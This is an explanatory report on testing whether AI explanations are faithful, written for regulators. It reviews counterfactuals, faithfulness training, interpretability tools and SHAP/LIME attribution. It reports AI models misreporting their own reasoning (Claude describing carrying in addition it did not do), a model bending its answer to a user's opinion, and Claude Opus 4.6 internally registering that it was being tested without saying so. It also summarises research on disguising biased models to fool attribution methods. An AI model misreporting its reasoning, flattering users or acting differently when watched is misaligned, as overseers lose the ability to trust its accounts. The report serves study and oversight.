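The omission rates probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. In the adviser task, the researchers compared the best of fifteen uncited factors with the worst of three cited ones. With only three runs per factor, an uncited factor would sometimes come out ahead by chance. The prompt task gives lower rates partly because each prompt has at most four factors, so the model can omit at most one. On the other hand, the instructions told the models to consider what would happen if each factor were different or were the only one known, which is help that an ordinary request for reasons doesn't give.

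GPT-5.4 omitted a more sufficient factor in 76% of adviser responses with reasoning turned off, and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the factors it cited did not steadily improve with more reasoning. Mayne and colleagues also found that extra reasoning made little difference to their prediction scores.

An agency could instead ask the model what change would have reversed its decision. This is close to the explanation the CJEU suggested for CK. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their own decisions. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, they proposed smaller edits that agreed more with human judgement but were less faithful. A caseworker would probably prefer those edits, so the agency should rerun the model on any proposed edit before sending the letter.

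### How can an explanation be helpful and insufficient?

The invented benefit model shows how these findings fit together, because its explanation is helpful but insufficient. The model refuses a claim only if the weeks are too few and the transcript is long, but the explanation cites only the weeks. A reader will correctly predict that adding weeks to the same claim would lead to approval, but will wrongly predict a refusal for someone else with too few weeks and a short transcript. In Pawar and colleagues' terms, the number of weeks is necessary for the refusal but not sufficient.

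The tests also give the reader different amounts of information. In Mayne's test, the reader sees the whole original case and predicts the model's output for a new case that differs in at most two features. In Nguyen's, the new inputs must fit the explanation but can differ from the original in every other way. When Mayne's team allowed more features to differ, the prediction score for Qwen3-32B fell steadily, as one would expect if explanations work best for cases close to the original.

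Mayne's test is therefore closer to the situation of a claimant who wants to know whether one more document would change her own result, while Nguyen's is closer to that of an auditor who reads a thousand explanations and tries to work out the office's policy. The auditor has less reason to trust the explanations, as does an official who uses one explanation as a precedent for other cases.

### Can training make explanations more predictive?

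Developers can reward a model directly for explanations that help readers predict its answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with reasoning traces. They ran a model on each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. A second model read the trace from the hinted version and predicted the answer to the version without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace to state that the hint had influenced it, making up to ten attempts until the second model predicted correctly. Training then made the successful rewrites more likely and the original traces less likely.

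After training, a monitor could detect 87% of hint-driven answers from the trace on a set of logic questions, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. A combined score for detection and false alarms typically rose by about 35 points. Telling a model how the test worked also helped, but much less than training.

In one example, the user suggested that it was not morally unacceptable for a woman to eat her husband's last donut. Before training, the model agreed, and its trace mentioned the user's opinion but not its influence on the answer. After training, the model wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Its answer still followed the user's opinion because the training rewarded it for disclosing that influence, not for answering independently.

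The low rate of false alarms is good evidence that the training made the traces more faithful and did not only raise the score. A model that had learned only to report relying on the hint would also have done so when the hint made no difference. The improvement also carried over to hints that the model had not seen in training. However, the score shows only that the trace correctly identifies whether the hint was decisive. The donut trace also describes the model reaching one answer and then adjusting it, and the score does not show that this happened. The rewriting step could have taught the model to produce this description.

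The improvement was also narrow. Training barely helped with hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, raising their combined score from 53% to 57%. In a benefit file, a note that a doctor's letter is unreliable might work like such a hint, and the trained model could still leave it out of its explanation.

Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary related questions without hints, which are closer to what a claimant would ask. Correct predictions rose by only about 2 points. On professional law questions and one set of ethics questions, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the traces. Neither kind of training improved performance on the other kind of question, so an agency can't assume that training a model to report one kind of influence will make it report others.

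*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes another method, which rewards a model when its statements about its behaviour match what it does. For example, if a model states that it refuses requests involving cultural discrimination, it should refuse them in practice. Developers can make the two match by correcting the statement or by changing the behaviour. A benefit office might welcome a change in behaviour, since a model that decides on its stated grounds is easier to supervise. But the changed model would decide differently from the one the office had tested, so the office would have to repeat its accuracy tests before using it. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points even in Hase and Potts's experiments, which did not set out to change the answers.

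## Can a model's internal activity confirm its explanation?

An explanation can help people predict a model's outputs and still describe the wrong process. Tests that change the input and compare the outputs can miss this because they don't measure what happens in between. Researchers with access to the model itself can examine its internal activity.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, or hidden states. The model's parameters stay the same after training, but its activations change with the input.

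### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a benefit office suspects that its model infers disability from indirect clues in a file. Testers could run the model on 500 files from disabled claimants and 500 from others, and record the activations at one layer. They could then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe can distinguish the two groups in new files, the activations contain information about disability.

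Finding information in a model's activations doesn't mean the model uses it, just as a referee may notice that a claimant has a cold without letting it affect the ruling. To find out whether the model uses the information, the testers have to change the activations, let the model finish its computation and see whether the recommendation changes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the internal components that represented Texas and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An explanation that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas would therefore have been right, but it would have been incomplete because the researchers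 also found a second path directly from Dallas to Austin.

In one example, the researchers described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude which other symptom a doctor should check for. Claude chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Components representing pre-eclampsia were active before Claude answered, although the question never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence for Claude's explanation.

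### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The same study found a wrong explanation. To trace how Claude adds, the researchers built a replacement model, which imitates part of Claude with 30 million components that people can often interpret. They then mapped which components contributed to the answer to 36 + 59.

Claude had worked out 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, with a component for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a component for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, with a component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a component for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95.

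When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". Part of this is close to the truth, since the model did look up the sum of 6 and 9. But it made a rough estimate instead of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process.

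The researchers also tested whether the label on the component for 6 and 9 was accurate. The component was active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Claude had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. Replacing the component with the one for 9 and 9 changed Claude's answer to 1998.

Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying would do well in a prediction test, because anyone who believed it would expect correct answers to other sums, and Claude usually gives them. But if a bad estimate made the answer wrong by ten, someone relying on the explanation would look for the fault in a carrying step that never happened.

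These are the study's successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model doesn't explain how information moves between tokens, and it leaves errors that nobody can interpret. Adding two numbers is also much simpler than assessing a benefit file.

### NeuroFaith

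Tracing each explanation this way takes too much work to check thousands of letters. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, automated a narrower check in three steps:

1. A second language model reads the explanation and lists the concepts it gives as reasons.
2. For each concept, the researchers either look for it in the activations or remove it from them to see whether the model's answer depends on it.
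3. The score is the share of the listed concepts that pass.

They searched the model's activations for concepts as it answered questions that need two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If the model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film, the concept to look for is Bergman. The search uses Patchscopes, a tool that has a language model put the activations into words. If Bergman appears in at least one of the activations examined, the explanation counts as faithful. Like a probe, this method shows that the concept is present, but not that the model used it.

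The second test, removal, is stronger. The researchers used it when models sorted news articles and legal documents into categories. For each concept, such as business, they subtracted the average activation for texts without it from the average for texts with it. This gives a direction c, which they removed from the activation h in increasing amounts:

h → h − λc, with λ rising from 0 to 1

If this has a statistically clear effect on the probability of the model's answer, in the right direction, the concept passes.

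The table gives the average scores when the model's answer was correct.

| Model | Two-step questions | News articles | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Explanations of wrong answers usually scored lower, but not always. For the largest Gemma model, the score on legal documents fell from 53.0% to 31.6% when the answer was wrong. People with grounds to appeal would therefore tend to get less reliable explanations.

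The two-step scores are harder to interpret. Even when the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the correct intermediate fact in their activations only 48% to 65% of the time. The models may have taken a shortcut, as Claude partly did with Dallas, or Patchscopes may have missed the fact.

The score also doesn't reflect anything the explanation leaves out. If a claimant's nationality and work history both influenced a refusal, a letter that mentioned only her work history would get a perfect score.

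Bhan and colleagues also tried to make explanations more faithful. They found a direction in the activations that separated faithful from unfaithful explanations, and added it while the model was writing. On the two-step questions, this turned between 8.7% and 11.1% of the Gemma models' unfaithful explanations into faithful ones, as measured by NeuroFaith itself.

### Turning activations into English

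NeuroFaith tests only the concepts an explanation mentions, so it can't discover a driver the explanation omits. A natural language autoencoder might, because it describes an activation in ordinary English without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built this tool at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy writes a description of an activation, the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the first when the second succeeds.

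If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the measure of success is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over many activations. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The versions for Anthropic's models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The tool has helped researchers find real faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

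But a good score doesn't make a description true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the second copy needs only enough information to identify the activation, much as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. The descriptions do contain false claims. One might name a king the text never mentions, for example. Anyone can check that against the text, but a false claim about why the model refused a benefit is much harder to catch.

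*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The model, Qwen3-8B, saw 30 questions with a square marking the correct option, then one with the square on a wrong option. The descriptions stopped improving on this test after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, and a redesigned tool did no better. Penalising false claims throughout training made the descriptions more accurate but also vaguer.

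*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading labels from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked another language model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour, with and without tools for reading activations. None of the three tools, including the autoencoder, improved its predictions.

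The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but in cases where an edit changed the behaviour, they included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. A description that mentioned a refused claimant's nationality and the refusal would not show whether her nationality led to the refusal.

These tools have done better on models that researchers trained to hide something, such as a secret word. A secret word stands out in the activations because it isn't in the input. But a claimant's nationality is already in the file the model reads, so finding it in the activations is little evidence that it drove the output.

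### Can a model report its own internal states?

Confirming an explanation would be simpler if a model could examine its own activations and report what it found. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes and doesn't come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, which the experiments could test only indirectly.

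Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey added it at the best layer and strength. In one example, the model reported the pattern before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

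Even in the successful trials, the rest of Claude's report may be invented. For example, Claude described the capital letters as "overly intense", and the experiment could not confirm that description. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and the set-up unnatural.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a downloadable model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that a concept had been added to its internal activity. Adding one raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, although the model did much better with better prompts. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could match some apparent introspection, which is a further reason for caution. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence as mixed. No model in these experiments had to report why it made a decision, which a refusal letter needs to explain.

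### Training models to explain themselves

Training produces much better results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers removed hints from questions, recorded whether Qwen3-8B changed its answer, and trained the model to predict the outcome. They also trained it to predict the effects of changes to its activations. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

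| Who predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour | After removing a hint | After changing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Qwen's lead over Llama suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that other models lack. However, when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama to predict the effects of edits to ordinary prompts, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. If that result holds generally, a regulator could train an independent model to predict how a supplier's model behaves, instead of relying on the supplier's model to explain itself.

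*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on explanations of an earlier version's behaviour often described their own current behaviour more faithfully than the earlier version's. Trained explanations may therefore often stay current when a supplier updates its model. The effect held only while the old explanations still matched the current behaviour fairly well, so a large change to the model could still make its explanations out of date.

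Most of this training teaches a model to answer narrow questions, such as whether removing a hint would change its answer. A refusal letter has to identify, from everything in the file, the factors that drove the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) comes closer to that task by rewarding a model for mentioning the factors that influenced its decision and leaving out the others. But the reward was based on the original model's decisions, and the trained model may decide differently.

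Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations. A very large Qwen model improved from 59% to 68% at recognising when a hint had determined its answer, but the small one did not improve. On ordinary prompts, the explanations helped weaker readers predict the model's behaviour. They misled stronger readers by confidently claiming that specific changes would alter that behaviour, when often the changes would not have done so. An official might find a letter containing such specific claims more convincing than a vague one.

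### What could a regulator use now?

Reading or changing a model's activations requires its weights, or a supplier willing to run the tests. An agency that rents a closed model over the internet has neither by default. The tools are easier to get for downloadable models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published trained autoencoders for several of them.

These tools need a lot of computing, which limits what an agency can do with them. The main stage of training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. The tool then writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines. An hour-long benefit hearing might produce a transcript of 12,000 tokens, so describing all of it would take six million tokens, or about 45 novels' worth of text. The tool's developers consider more than about 10,000 tokens impractical even for a single case. By comparison, Karvonen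 and colleagues tested behaviours by editing the prompt, and each investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost about $1 to $2. Investigating a long benefit file this way would cost more but would require only the model's inputs and outputs.

The autoencoder's score of 0.6 to 0.8 measures how well the tool rebuilds activations from one layer. A regulator also shouldn't take it to mean that the tool has found 60% to 80% of the reasons for a decision.

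The main difficulty is that nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with a tool's results. Researchers can check a tool on hints and edited prompts, because they can get the answer by rerunning the model. But they most want to use the tool where rerunning can't help, and there they have to assume that it works equally well. The failure in Karvonen's test makes this assumption hard to accept for now.

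Regulators rely on tests, but a model might treat a test case differently from a real claim, and its test results would then be a poor guide to its later decisions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked in Claude Opus 4.6's activations for signs that the model was representing its situation as a test. The signs appeared in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The signs became more common when researchers pushed the activations in that direction, and usually less common when they made the questions more realistic. As Šekrst and Geld object, activity that merely tracked artificial wording could behave in the same way. Either way, a regulator could reasonably respond by making its test files look more like real ones.

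For individual decisions, these tools are best at suggesting what to test. Even this benefit may be small, because Karvonen's team found that Claude Opus could guess the causes in the autoencoder's published examples from a description of the behaviour alone. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat the tools' descriptions as testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious one as proof that nothing is wrong. If an office suspects that nationality affects its model's recommendations, it can change the nationality in the files and run them again. It should not be reassured just because a description of the activations contains nothing suspicious.

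## How can a regulator find out which inputs drive a model's output and its accuracy?

A regulator has to test separately whether an input changes a model's outputs and whether it makes them more accurate, because an input can change many outputs without improving them. A benefit office can find out whether nationality changes the model's recommendations by altering the nationality in its files and rerunning them. Testing accuracy is harder because it requires cases with known answers, such as patients who did or did not react badly to a drug.

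### Dividing up a risk score

Suppose a drug company's model uses a liver test and a patient's age to predict the risk of a dangerous reaction. These are its (invented) predictions for one patient:

| What the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% |
| Liver value only | 30% |
| Age only | 15% |
| Both | 45% |

Together, the two inputs raise the risk by 35 points. The liver value's share of those points depends on which input is added first. Adding the liver value first raises the risk from 10% to 30%, or 20 points. Adding it after age raises the risk from 15% to 45%, or 30 points. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so the liver value gets 25 points. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so it gets 10 points, which brings the total to 35.

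For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is any set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For a model with two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

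In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the model's prediction. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

However, most models can't make a prediction with an input missing. The company could train a separate model for every combination of inputs, but with 20 inputs it would need more than a million. SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the predictions. The points each input gets therefore depend on the comparison group. If the company uses healthy volunteers instead of hospital patients, the liver value may get more points, even though the model's prediction for the patient is still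 45%. A regulator who receives SHAP values should ask which comparison group the company used.

The number of combinations still doubles with every extra input. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a method called TreeSHAP avoids this problem for models built from decision trees. For most other models, software estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

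### Does the input make the model more accurate?

To answer this, the regulator can shuffle the input. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 past patients, including whether each had the reaction, and the model misclassifies 100 of them. Testers deal out the liver values at random, so that each patient gets a stranger's liver value and keeps everything else. Then they rerun the model and count the errors again. One shuffle may be lucky, so they repeat this and take the average. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on an input as

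model reliance = error with the input shuffled / error with the input intact

If shuffling the liver values raises the number of errors from 100 to 200, the model's reliance on those values is 2. If shuffling the ages leaves the number at 100, its reliance on age is 1, which means the model gets no accuracy from age.

Yet age added 10 points to the patient's predicted risk. Both results can be correct. If age has nothing to do with the reaction or with liver values in these patients, the model is in effect adding random points to people's scores, so replacing a patient's age with someone else's doesn't make its predictions less accurate. But if a patient lost access to the drug because of those 10 points, her age drove the decision, even though it shouldn't have.

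Reliance can fall below 1, which means that shuffling the input makes the model more accurate. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model whose predicted outcome rises with an input when the actual outcome falls.

Another test is to remove the input and train a new model. Without age, the company's new model would probably make fewer than 100 errors because it would no longer add the random points. But this tests a different model from the one the company submitted. Suppose the company has two liver tests that almost always agree. Even if the original model depended heavily on one of them, removing it would hardly affect accuracy, because the new model would use the other. Shuffling is therefore better for judging the submitted model, while retraining is better for deciding whether the input is necessary.

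Equally accurate models can rely on very different inputs, so a lender may be wrong to claim that its model has to use a sensitive input, such as applicants' nationality, to be accurate. Fisher and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest reliance on an input among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If the lowest value for nationality is close to 1, which means no reliance, the lender could have chosen a model that predicts nearly as well but barely uses nationality.

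### Finding shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that happens to go with the right answer in its training data but won't elsewhere. Shuffling can't expose a shortcut if the test data contain the same coincidence, because the shortcut improves accuracy on those data.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, found a shortcut using their new method, LIME. For each case, LIME generates many altered copies, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It chooses the weights to minimise

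Σ over z of π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

where f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the simple sum's output, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. If the original is a document, the copies have some of the words deleted.

The researchers first tried LIME on models simple enough to show which words mattered, and it found more than 90% of those words. They then used it on a model that classified online newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94% of messages it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

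When the researchers tested the model on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, little better than guessing. They also trained a version without many of the misleading words:

| Model | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Without many of the misleading words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing between the two models by their accuracy on newsgroup messages would have picked the worse one. To avoid a similar mistake, a drug regulator could ask for results from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. A sharp fall in accuracy would show that something the model learned doesn't apply at those hospitals, and an attribution could suggest what. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome the model had to predict. A model's reliance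 on the ID number would be hard to notice from its predictions alone, but an attribution would rank the number among the most influential inputs.

Someone still has to recognise the shortcut when an explanation shows it. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without and then with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number mentioning snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. These students had studied machine learning, and snow is easy to see. It would be much harder to notice that a model was using an unusual liver value as a sign of which laboratory had done the test.

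Shortcuts and other faults may also affect only some people. Suppose that 100 of the company's 1,000 patients have kidney disease, and the testers count the errors separately:

| Patients | Errors before shuffling liver values | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| 900 without kidney disease | 70 | 170 |
| 100 with kidney disease | 30 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 200 |

The overall reliance of 2 is an accurate average, but the model gets no benefit from the liver test in patients with kidney disease, and it gets 30% of them wrong. That figure comes from only 100 patients, so the regulator should ask for more data before relying on it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly warns in *Annexe 3* that a chart of an input's average effect can hide differences between groups, and it suggests also plotting the effect for each individual.

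### When the input is a document

A hearing transcript has no columns of values, such as liver test results, to shuffle. LIME deletes words instead, which suited the newsgroup model because its output depended only on which words were present. A language model's output also depends on word order and context, so deleting random words may leave text unlike anything the model would normally receive. The method could also require much more computation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain one prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and a laptop did this in under three seconds. An hour-long hearing produces a 12,000-token transcript, so a language model would have to process 60 million tokens across 5,000 copies to explain one recommendation.

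It makes more sense to test larger units, such as a doctor's letter, the employer's statement or a single fact. Matton and colleagues' method tests facts by rewriting one concept at a time. To test a whole document, such as the letter, testers can remove it from the file or swap it with another claimant's. Swapping is equivalent to shuffling, but testers must correct the names and dates, or the model may react to the mismatch. If they remove the letter instead, a language model may treat its absence as evidence that the claimant was never ill.

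Testers should reduce a written ruling to something they can count, such as approve or refuse, and run every version of the case file several times to allow for chance. They should also vary the settings, including the prompt, the model version and any laws or past cases that the software retrieves. A retrieved case, like a fact in the file, can drive a recommendation.

An input can change a model's outputs without making them more accurate. Suppose a benefit office takes 200 old appeals whose correct outcomes experienced referees have agreed on, and its tool gets 180 right. Testers delete the letterhead from every letter sent by a law firm. Twenty recommendations change, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, so the tool still gets 180 right. If rerunning the unchanged files changes hardly any recommendations, the letterhead drives the tool's output but adds nothing to its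 accuracy. An office that compared only the two totals would miss the letterhead's effect on individual recommendations.

### Inputs that go together

Shuffling creates combinations that don't exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. The training data contains no such patients, so the model's predictions for them are unreliable. If they are bad, the errors rise and pregnancy looks more important than it is.

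They demonstrated this with simulated data generated from a formula they had written, so they knew how much each of the ten inputs mattered. Five inputs had the same weight. When two of these were strongly correlated, shuffling ranked them above the other three, and often above an input whose true weight was 20% higher. This happened with two flexible kinds of model, random forests and neural networks, but simple linear models kept the correct ranking.

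*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that shuffling can rate an input as important even when another input is almost a copy of it. A regulator might then conclude that the company needs both liver tests when either would do. SHAP has a related weakness. It usually fills gaps with other patients' values, which ignores correlations between inputs and can also create combinations of values that no patient could have.

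Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the input, or shuffling the input's values only among similar cases, for example by swapping pregnancy status between women of about the same age. The second method measures what the input adds to the information in the other inputs. Testers can also shuffle both liver tests together to measure how much the model depends on liver function, without estimating each test's separate contribution.

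### Can a regulator trust the attribution?

Attributions may depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types, such as linear models and models built from decision trees, that made identical predictions. It found that SHAP and LIME gave them systematically different attributions. Two banks using different types of model could therefore give an applicant the same score and refuse her, but send her different principal reasons, each correctly calculated.

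This isn't necessarily an error. Two models can give the same result for every real applicant but different results when someone alters an application, in which case their outputs do have different drivers. But the paper notes that audits typically report SHAP values for the chosen model without checking whether they would differ for another accurate model. The applicant would therefore never learn that the reasons she was given depended on which model the bank chose.

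Different methods can also disagree about the same model. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on data with known answers and found that none was best in every setting. It warns that choosing a method by reputation can produce plausible but inaccurate explanations. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases in which SHAP scores mislead people about which input matters. LIME users must set how close an altered copy has to be to count as nearby, and the ICO warns that small changes to this setting can produce very different explanations.

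A supplier might also want to mislead the regulator. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could disguise a model that judged people purely by race or gender so that both methods produced innocent-looking explanations. A regulator should also compare the model's decisions about real people from different groups.

Even an honestly reported, correctly calculated SHAP value may not answer a regulator's question. Suppose our patient's liver value is 100, and the model gives her a 45% risk for any value between 80 and 120. Most other patients have values below 80, where the predicted risk is much lower. SHAP can then assign 25 points to her liver value because it compares her with those patients, even though a small improvement in the value would not change her predicted risk.

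Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods whose amounts add up to the prediction and which treat inputs separately when the inputs don't interact. SHAP meets both conditions. For any attribution an input might get, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that input, there is a model that combines the two. So a person who sees only the attribution can't reliably tell whether raising the input would raise the output, lower it or do nothing. In the language of medical tests,

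specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that exists and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. A coin toss does equally well, with 50% for both.

This is a worst-case result for flexible models such as neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, and it might not hold for the models people actually train. To check, the researchers trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. In almost all the experiments, SHAP did about as well as random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

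Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that some rules for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results. The rules may have had no effect, but the Shapley values could not establish that.

The researchers recommend asking the model directly, by changing the input many times and looking at the output. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula for the chance of finding such an effect with n random changes is

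sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

Five runs are enough for a sensitivity of 92%, and the test produces no false positives. An effect might appear only when several inputs change together, so inputs also need to be tested in combination. For ten inputs, this takes about 20,000 runs, which is still little computing time for a model whose input is a table of numbers.

SHAP remains useful for dividing a model's score among its inputs and suggesting what to test. The EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in medicine manufacturing, would call for this kind of attribution. But readers may draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation that states in plain language what readers can and cannot conclude from it, based on mathematical guarantees. The paper develops one card for SHAP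 in medical diagnosis and another for counterfactuals in loan decisions.

### An error nearby

Suppose LIME shows that a loan applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for more money, which seems absurd to her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that she can conclude only that the model's estimate is wrong for someone similar to her, not that the bank was wrong to refuse her. This is true even if her intuition about loans is correct and LIME describes the model well.

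For example, the bank might lend only to people with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The model estimates her chance at 30%, and her true chance, given the facts in her application, is 32%. For people like her who ask for €5,000 more, the model estimates 40%, but the true chance is 28%. The model has a fault, but she would not qualify either way.

The paper proves similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for a set of facts sufficient to keep the decision the same. Either kind of explanation can show that the bank would decide a similar case wrongly, but not that it decided her case wrongly. The proofs don't cover SHAP, but the researchers expect their conclusion to hold for other explanation methods.

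A regulator can do more with this evidence than the applicant can, because it doesn't have to show that a particular refusal was wrong. If the model makes an error on inputs close to one applicant's, that is a good reason to test it on others like her.

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that anyone seeking to overturn a single decision look for wrong information in the file, relevant evidence that the model never received, or disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers used. If 35 would approve the applicant and 65 would refuse her, at least 35 must be wrong about what her application justifies, whichever answer is correct. The bank's own model also depends on such arbitrary choices, so the refusal is partly due to luck, which a SHAP chart for that model would not show.

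### What access does a regulator need?

A regulator can run many of these tests without seeing inside the model:

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals and LIME | The ability to run the model on altered cases |
| SHAP | The same, plus a comparison group |
| Shuffling, subgroup tests and tests at other sites | The ability to run the model, plus cases with known outcomes |
| Removing an input and retraining, or comparing equally good models | The training data and training procedure |
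| Reading or changing activations | The model's weights |

For a benefit tool built on a commercial language model, the agency can usually do everything in the first three rows. It can't retrain the underlying model, and the tool's supplier may not be able to either if it rents the model from someone else.

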